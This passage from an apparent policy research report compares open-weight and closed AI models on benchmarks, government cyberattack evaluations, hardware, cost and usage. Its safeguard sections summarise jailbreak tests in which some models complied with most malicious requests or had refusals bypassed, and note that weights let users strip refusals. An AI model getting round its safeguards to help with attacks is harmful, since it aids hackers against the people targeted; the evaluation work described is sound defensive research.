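This reading of the evidence seems reasonable. Practising on thousands of coding tasks teaches a model to code, even if the developer chose those tasks with a benchmark in mind. Models trained this way should be weaker where practice material is scarce or private, and Lambert expects open-weight developers to struggle most with specialised work in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare. The WeirdML team also suspects that the lag is longer on real work than on private tests, but calls this speculation.

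The main counter-argument is that testers get worse results from open-weight models than the models' developers would. To keep questions secret, testers often run these models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. A fault in a host's software can make a model perform slightly worse without anyone noticing. The WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI all use such hosts, so the problem affects private tests in particular.

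Small choices in how a test is set up can greatly affect a model's score. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The closed model GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, and 99% with new software connecting it to the test, according to an ARC Prize Foundation post reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). That 36-point difference is nearly twice the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on PortBench. A developer can tune such software for its own model on a public test, but on a private test the tuning depends on the tester's effort.

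CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for errors, so poor hosting probably doesn't explain the PortBench result. But those two checks used science and mathematics questions, so they don't rule out a poor set-up for long programming tasks.

A better experiment would separate these explanations. A tester could write one large set of questions, publish a random half, and wait for developers to train new models. Both halves would be equally difficult, and the same tester would run every model on both in the same way. The extra overfitting by open-weight developers would then be

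(open public score − open private score) − (closed public score − closed private score)

Suppose an open-weight model scores 70 on the public half of a benchmark and 60 on the private half, while a closed model scores 82 and 80. The open-weight model drops 10 points and the closed model drops 2, a difference of 8 points. This comparison would still miss the effect of training on similar tasks, which raises scores on both halves.

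## Tests of dangerous capabilities by public institutes and independent evaluators

A general index cannot show how well an open-weight model hacks computers or helps someone work with a pathogen, so government institutes test these abilities directly. Most of their published results are about cyberattacks, where they found the best open-weight models of 2026 to be roughly four to seven months behind closed ones. In December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a closed model from June. The institutes' reports do not estimate a lag for biology.

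### Why a general lag may not carry over

In 2026 the leading closed models improved unusually fast at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders in April, was seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Open-weight models could therefore keep their usual lag on general tests and still fall well behind in hacking.

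Developers can also limit a particular skill. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But hacking draws on programming, which open-weight developers train for heavily, so a model may get better at hacking without anyone intending it.

### Seventy short tasks and a simulated company network

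AISI used two kinds of test for its July 2026 estimate. The first has 70 short tasks, each on a single skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in software. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would usually need:

| Level | Experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
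| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at all four levels, though the top level, expert, had only eight tasks, which is too few to conclude much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

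The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its score was the average number of steps it completed.

On this cyber range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it was new. AISI's headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag therefore slightly understates DeepSeek's lag on this range.

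AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. When a model stalls, the step count doesn't show whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The simulated network also has no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model that completes the range can attack a weakly defended network but might fail against a well-defended one.

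In its earlier internal tests, AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. AISI gives only that range for those tests, so outsiders can't check how much of the narrowing comes from the choice of models. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not adapt its set-up to maximise their performance.

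The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in capability AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps, though later tests provide some evidence.

### CAISI's reports and its 400-point scale

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so CAISI's reports compare Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones. The two comparisons usually overlap, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and most of the strongest American models are closed.

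CAISI began the series in September 2025 with three DeepSeek models and four American ones, which it ran on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the gap between the American and DeepSeek models was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek-V3.1. The announcement is openly partisan, with the Commerce Secretary declaring that "American AI dominates", so the scores are a better guide to the models' performance than the summary.

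CAISI listed many of those scores again when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. CVE-Bench measures whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications. Cybench has 40 problems from professional "capture the flag" contests, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

| Model | Access | CVE-Bench (%) | Cybench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
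| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | Open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 26.7 | 16.7 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored below Opus 4 on both tests. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May, so Kimi K2 Thinking was more than five months behind, which fits AISI's range for 2025. On Cybench, the best open-weight model was the American gpt-oss, which beat even Opus 4. In a comparison between countries, this result would count as an American success, which would obscure the fact that an open-weight model outscored a closed one.

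In 2026 CAISI began to publish combined scores. Like Epoch AI, it uses item response theory, but a simpler version in which a model's chance of success depends only on the difference between its capability and the task's difficulty. CAISI expresses capability on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

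In its evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, CAISI scored the model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves a task 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), GPT-5.5 should solve it about 78% of the time. CAISI assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply, whereas Epoch AI's ECI estimates this sharpness, or slope, separately for each benchmark.

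CAISI judged DeepSeek-V4-Pro to be about level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results suggested it was level with models only two months older. The longer lag seems more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them were not public. CAISI's estimate is also close to the 8.5 months that ECI gives for the same model, though DeepSeek's is close to the 2.2 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

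GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier. CAISI found it similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in cyber capability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI had also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks.

Because of the jump in April, this short lag meant a large capability gap. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of CAISI's 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems, and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working exploit, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

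### What the models refused to do

CAISI measured capability with the closed models' system-level safeguards turned off, to find the upper limit of what the models could do. It tested safeguards separately, on the versions available to the public.

In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. The American reference models complied with 8%. Nine months later, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 clearly malicious requests. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

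But GLM-5.2 never refused during ten longer tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive work unless the request is openly malicious. A test of only short malicious questions would therefore have made the model look much safer than it was.

Anthropic tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose both the attacks and the comparison, so it would be useful for a neutral party to repeat the tests. Still, the result is consistent with CAISI's findings on the previous model.

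All these results are a lower limit on what a determined user could get from the models. CAISI tested them only with prompts, and someone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American institutes tested it together and released the results on 23 July, while the model was still closed. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has these results:

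| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks that reached the most serious outcome | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Runs that completed The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Shen (2026) reports the 76% in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and notes that the institutes did not name the American models. The average is 19 points above Mythos Preview's score in CAISI's report of 8 July. Most of the difference probably comes from stronger models rather than changes in testing conditions, because GLM-5.2's score rose by less than three points between the two reports.

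Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, but in one of ten attempts it attacked a whole simulated network from start to finish, which four publicly released closed models had already done. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%, so it shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but not how often. Even a low rate matters to defenders, because an attacker who runs the model privately can retry as often as they can afford to.

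The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber level on ExploitBench alone, making it less certain than their estimates for the other models. They did not estimate the lag in months.

The security company Irregular later ran Kimi K3 on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes it as the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.2 had solved none. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, and closed models first solved challenges in early 2026, about half a year before an open-weight model did. Kimi K3 solved none of the challenges in a harder set that requires original research on real software.

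### GLM-5.3 and a cyber version of ECI

GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 within about two months. In its 17 September assessment, quoted by Fasano and colleagues, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

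Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found that its ability to develop exploits was more than twice that of its predecessor, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That shows fast progress at one developer, but without a closed model for comparison, it doesn't show how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) estimates that GLM-5.3 is at the level of cyber capability the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The estimate uses the Cyber ECI, which applies the ECI method to cyber tests alone.

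In June, Epoch AI built the index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model develops exploits. They included Cybench, CVE-Bench, ExploitBench, all four levels of AISI's short tasks, and two of AISI's cyber ranges. If the October version used a similar list, its agreement with AISI and CAISI is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three organisations were partly analysing the same results.

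Anthropic's post describes both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview as able to build complete exploits without human help, and says that models of this kind "have now arrived", but this doesn't mean that the two are equally good at it. GLM-5.3 was out by 17 September. If Epoch AI counted back from that model's release, GLM-5.3 was level with the closed frontier of mid-March at the latest, some weeks before Mythos Preview.

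Even so, GLM-5.3 could do harm outside a simulation. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that the model had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the frontier of June

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial text-prediction stage. On 8 December 2026, about a month after the model's weights were released, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had matched Mythos 5, which represented the frontier of closed models in June, on three new cyber ranges. No open-weight model had reached this level before.

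The new ranges have stronger defences than The Last Ones. One of them, Doing Life, is a small company network with patched machines and real-time antivirus software. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. Neither model completed the hardest range. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and from 6% to 51% for Mythos 5, so the models could still differ a good deal.

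Faisal (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any requests. Whatever Moonshot did to reduce its hacking ability, the model was still the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks that AISI had reported on.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, a lag of just under five months. However, Epoch AI found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. If Mythos Preview could have done as well on the new ranges, the lag would be nearly seven months, counting from its limited release in April. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July and that the models anyone can download have become more capable.

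Open-weight models matched at least part of April's jump, and took about as long to do so as they had to match earlier, smaller advances.

### Why the estimates differ

Lyptus Research also estimated that open-weight models are 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. It used 291 tasks to measure the length of cyber tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human. The table lists all the lags measured in 2026, with the last one calculated from release dates.

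| Tester | Open-weight model | What it tested | Closed model at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (below Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | All subjects | GPT-5 | 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
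| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Lyptus Research | Several | Length of cyber task | – | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | – | 6–7 |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | Mythos 5 | 5 |

Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on long tasks, which is the clearest pattern in the evidence. AISI found this for both of the models it tested in July, using the same closed models for comparison. Irregular likewise thinks that open-weight models lack reliability over long operations more than they lack basic knowledge of cybersecurity. It is less clear whether the lag is longer for cyber than for general capability. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that the cyber lag is two months shorter. Epoch AI's results suggest that it is longer, at six to seven months compared with four for general capability, but the general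 lag rises to six months under the stricter rule for catching up.

A model's token budget, the amount of text it may read and write during a test, can greatly affect its results. In Lyptus Research's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and tasks of 10.5 hours with ten million. The length of task that leading models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress.

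The token budget changes the lag only if it helps open-weight and closed models by different amounts. AISI checked this by raising the limit on its short tasks to 50 million tokens and using its full set of 96 tasks. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

Token budgets are also hard to compare between institutes. CAISI allows a million weighted tokens on its capture-the-flag problems. Output tokens count in full and new input tokens count at 23%. All input, including text the model rereads at every step, counts at another 2%. A model that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which one million are new, would use 830,000 weighted tokens and stay within the limit.

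Testers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model's best performance. CAISI runs every model with the same simple agent software, which is fair but may suit some models better than others. Attackers with plenty of time might get better results than AISI did, so the true lag could be shorter than the measured one.

**Comparison models.** AISI and CAISI estimate an open-weight model's lag by finding the closed model it most resembles, so they measure the lag in whole release cycles. If no closed model comes close, the estimate can be off by a month or more. The choice of closed model also depends on the test. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 16 points on ExploitBench but trailed it by 5 points on CAISI's capture-the-flag problems. Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, so counting it as part of the frontier makes sense for defenders who had access from April, but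 most did not.

### Much thinner evidence on biology

AISI's July study covers only cyber capabilities, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions from it about anything else. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI scored only whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, without checking accuracy. A detailed wrong answer would score as highly as a correct one, so the test measures how readily a model helps rather than its capability.

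CAISI's report comes closest to a capability comparison with two general science benchmarks that cover physics, chemistry and biology together. On GPQA Diamond, which uses graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On FrontierScience, which uses harder olympiad problems, they scored 74.5%, 79.5% and 83.0% respectively, each with a standard error of about three points.

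Open-weight models therefore seem to have nearly caught up in textbook science, but GPQA Diamond is now too easy to separate strong models. Neither benchmark tests whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work, where its help would be most dangerous.

Biology is probably harder to test than hacking. Software can check whether a model has taken over a simulated network, while judging laboratory advice takes experts or real experiments. Developers' choices about training data may also matter more in biology, since a model trained without the dangerous material could be years behind in that subject while keeping up in all others. So a lag of four to seven months in hacking is a poor guide to the lag in biology.

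## Evidence on who runs open-weight models, on what hardware and at what cost

Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, but running it takes enough fast memory to hold all its weights. Kimi K3 needs a server with at least eight of the newest data-centre chips. Smaller models fit on a gaming card, and in August 2025 the best of them were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. People can also rent large models from hosting companies. On one marketplace, OpenRouter, open-weight models' share of traffic rose from about a third in late 2025 to more than half in 2026. There are no comparable records of private use.

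### How much memory a model needs

Models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs). The GPUs read the weights again for each new token, so the weights have to sit in their memory:

memory for weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

A byte is 8 bits, so a 16-bit weight takes two bytes and a 4-bit weight takes half a byte.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
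| Qwen 3.6 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

The 4-bit column applies to Kimi K3 because Moonshot published the weights in that form. The files total 1,561 GB, according to Spheron, a GPU rental company, which is about 160 GB more than the formula gives. The 4-bit format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which accounts for about 88 GB of the difference, and Moonshot left some weights at 16 bits.

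Quantisation usually lets people shrink a model after its release, but Moonshot has already made most of that reduction itself. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the later stages of training prepared the model to work at 4 bits. Compressing it much further will probably make it worse.

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that processes each token with 16 of its 896 experts, using 104 billion parameters. This saves much computation but no memory, since the next token may need different experts. The GPUs therefore hold about 27 times as many weights as they use for each token.

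### Servers for the largest models

A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has 2,304 GB of memory, which leaves about 743 GB for the text that users send and the model writes. Eight of the older B200 chips have 1,536 GB, which is 25 GB too little to hold the model. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with a widely used open-source program, lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips or eight AMD MI350X or MI355X chips. It recommends several servers for production traffic. Yotta Labs (2026), another company that sells computing power, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for that purpose.

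The higher figure matters to a company with thousands of customers. Someone who wants a single private copy needs only the eight chips, and can rent them. At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, that would cost $960 a day. The hardware requirement therefore keeps Kimi K3 off home computers but does little to stop an organised group that has a modest budget, the skill to set the model up and a data centre willing to rent to it.

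### What fits on a gaming card

Epoch AI worked out how large a model could fit entirely on one consumer graphics card. Besides the weights, the card has to store a cache of the text so far, plus some overhead for the software. Nvidia's RTX 4090 is sold with 24 GB, or 22.4 gibibytes (GiB), the slightly larger unit that software uses to measure memory. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits just fits:

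13.6 (weights) + 6.6 (cache) + 2.0 (overhead) = 22.2 GiB

Each weight takes slightly more than half a byte because of the same kind of extra data that enlarges Kimi K3's files. The newer RTX 5090, with 32 GB, can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters.

These limits assume about 8,000 tokens of text. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens on average, which increases the cache to about 15 GiB and would leave room on an RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters. A user can run a larger model by moving part of it to the computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

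### How far behind a gaming card is

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that can run on a single consumer graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For each of four measures, it drew one trend line through the best small open models and another through the best models of any kind, then calculated the average gap between the lines.

| Measure | Average lag in months |
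|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | 12.4 |

On GPQA Diamond, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

The lag is longest on LM Arena, the only one of the four measures based on users' preferences rather than set questions. That fits Epoch AI's warning that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. However, the lag on LM Arena was shrinking, because small open models were gaining 125 points a year there and frontier models 80.

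Epoch AI had not published an update by October 2026, and the later evidence is thin. In May 2026 the blog Intelligibberish (2026) listed a SWE-Bench Verified score of 77.2% for Qwen 3.6 27B, which runs at 30–40 tokens a second on an RTX 4090 gaming card. CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2, one of the largest open-weight models. The smaller model's higher score is more likely to come from a more favourable test set-up, or from training aimed at the benchmark, than from better programming ability.

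Osman's forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) implies that a capability would take roughly two years to get from a closed model to a gaming card, about twice the upper end of Epoch AI's range. Osman expects one RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, and GLM-5.2 was already four to seven months behind closed models in AISI's cyber tests. The estimate may be longer because Osman is asking for equal performance in real work rather than on benchmarks, or because the largest models have grown faster than the memory on gaming cards.

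### What a run costs

AISI's price comparison from its July 2026 cyber tests covers a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network and the average cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Model | 100-million-token run | Task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | About $85 | $15.17 |
| 1 | GLM-5.2 (open) | $46 | $6.12 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | About $85 | $12.50 |
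| 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

One run on Opus 4.5 costs as much as 71 runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But retries help only if the model has some chance of success, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got less far through the network. Cost per task is a fairer comparison because both models did the same work, though it leaves out every task on which the closed model was more reliable.

DeepSeek's price works out at about 1.2 cents per million tokens. It is probably this low mostly because a model attacking a network rereads its earlier work at every step, and hosts usually charge much less for text they have recently processed.

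All these amounts use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers and warns that the real costs may differ. Someone with a private server pays for it whether or not it is busy, while a host spreads the cost over many customers. Running a model privately could therefore cost far more per token than using it through a host, especially for occasional use.

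*The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of about five to ten a year. At that rate, work that cost $46 in July 2026 would cost $5 to $9 a year later.

In one of Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working Firefox exploits for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, so the test did not measure the cost of finding an unknown flaw.

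### What OpenRouter's traffic shows

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to hundreds of open and closed models through one service. It records the model and number of tokens for each request, so it can measure use, while Hugging Face can count only downloads.

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. The share processed by open-weight models had grown to about a third by late 2025. Over the year, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% of tokens and other open-weight models 13.7%. The Chinese share ranged from 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Alibaba's Qwen models, which ranked second.

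About 52% of open-weight tokens went to roleplay, such as interactive fiction and conversations with invented characters, and 15–20% to programming. The researchers suggest that roleplayers choose open-weight models partly because these have fewer content filters. They took the categories from an automatic classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of requests, and did not see any prompts themselves. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt.

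OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Open-weight models also gained share. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz (2026) puts them at 69.1% of the tokens attributed to a named model in OpenRouter's data for one week in mid-2026. By September, the seven most used models all had open weights, according to NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report.

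Seven of the ten leading open-weight developers on OpenRouter are in China, and together they account for 83% of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of 210 trillion weekly tokens in late November.

### Why tokens exaggerate the shift

Much of the growth comes from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one job. In October 2026 the average agent request contained about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person, because agents keep resending their earlier instructions, files and results. By November agents accounted for 79% of tokens, but only 54% of spending and 21% of requests.

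A share of tokens can therefore be very different from a share of money or of jobs done. Suppose open-weight models handle 69% of tokens at a tenth of the closed models' average price. Their share of spending is then

(0.69 × 0.1) ÷ (0.69 × 0.1 + 0.31) ≈ 18%

The price ratio is invented, but low prices do matter to OpenRouter's customers. The average price of a million paid tokens fell from $0.88 to $0.14 between January and November, and ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) reports that OpenRouter attributes 28% of the fall to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models.

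OpenRouter's customers are also an unusual group. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, call the platform representative, which seems overstated. A company that uses only Claude has little reason to go through a marketplace, and people who use ChatGPT directly never appear in the data. The platform attracts developers who compare models and care about price, which favours open-weight models.

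Promotions and large customers can distort the totals too. According to Dataconomy, free offers from developer tools pushed up the token count of the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5. In May 2025, one large account caused a spike in OpenRouter's figures for tool use.

The data are also weakest for the models that are easiest to run at home. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share on OpenRouter, yet models with fewer than a billion account for most downloads on Hugging Face. People may have lost interest in small models, or they may now run them on their own computers, where OpenRouter can't record their use.

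### American companies and Chinese models

In July 2026, American companies on OpenRouter sent about 58% of their tokens to Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. That share was triple the mid-January level and up from below 10% in early 2025. The figure covers only companies that had already chosen OpenRouter, so it does not measure the share for American businesses overall.

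In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the same trend. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) recounts that startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs call this a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

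The named companies are good evidence that adoption has gone beyond hobbyists and small startups, but they don't show how common it is, because the chairs were arguing for restrictions and had no reason to look for companies that had rejected Chinese models.

An open-weight model can run outside its developer's country. An American company can run Kimi K3 on its own servers or rent it from an American host without sending data to the model's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. Moonshot keeps some commercial control over the largest hosts through its licence. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. A smaller host, or a company that runs the model only for itself, does not need that agreement.

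### Attackers and other private users

Some direct evidence of misuse comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 24 November 2026, it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

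This evidence confirms that criminals use open-weight models, which test results alone could not establish. It does not separate attacks that used open-weight models from those that used resold access, so it gives no estimate of how much harm depends on open weights. Investigators often see only what an attacker did to a network, and an open-weight model, a closed model or a person could have produced the same commands.

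These sources miss private use because no outside party has to handle the requests. OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through its own service. The House chairs relied on companies whose use had become known, and the NCSC learns only of attacks that somebody notices. An RTX 4090 generating 35 tokens a second could produce about 3 million a day without any of that output appearing in these sources.

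## Forecasts of how many models will pass a compute threshold

A regulator that has to inspect every model above a compute threshold needs to know how many are coming, and download logs and hosting records only cover models that already exist. In spring 2025, one research team forecast that there would be 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, by the end of 2026, and another forecast about 30. One of the teams also forecast 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP matched the count in mid-2025, but the forecasts for 10²⁶ FLOP were probably too high.

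### From total compute to a number of models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts with all the computing power used for AI, works out how much goes to training models for release, and divides that among models of different sizes. Its historical data come from 296 entries in Epoch AI's database of notable models, covering 2017 to 2023. It excludes 2024 because many of that year's smaller models were still missing from the database.

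**Total compute.** Kumar and Manning had two growth rates to choose from. The training compute of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023. A forecast by Romeo Dean, written for the scenario *AI 2027*, has all AI computing growing 3.4-fold a year, because chips become more numerous and more efficient and AI developers use a larger share of them. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's rate three times as much weight:

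0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

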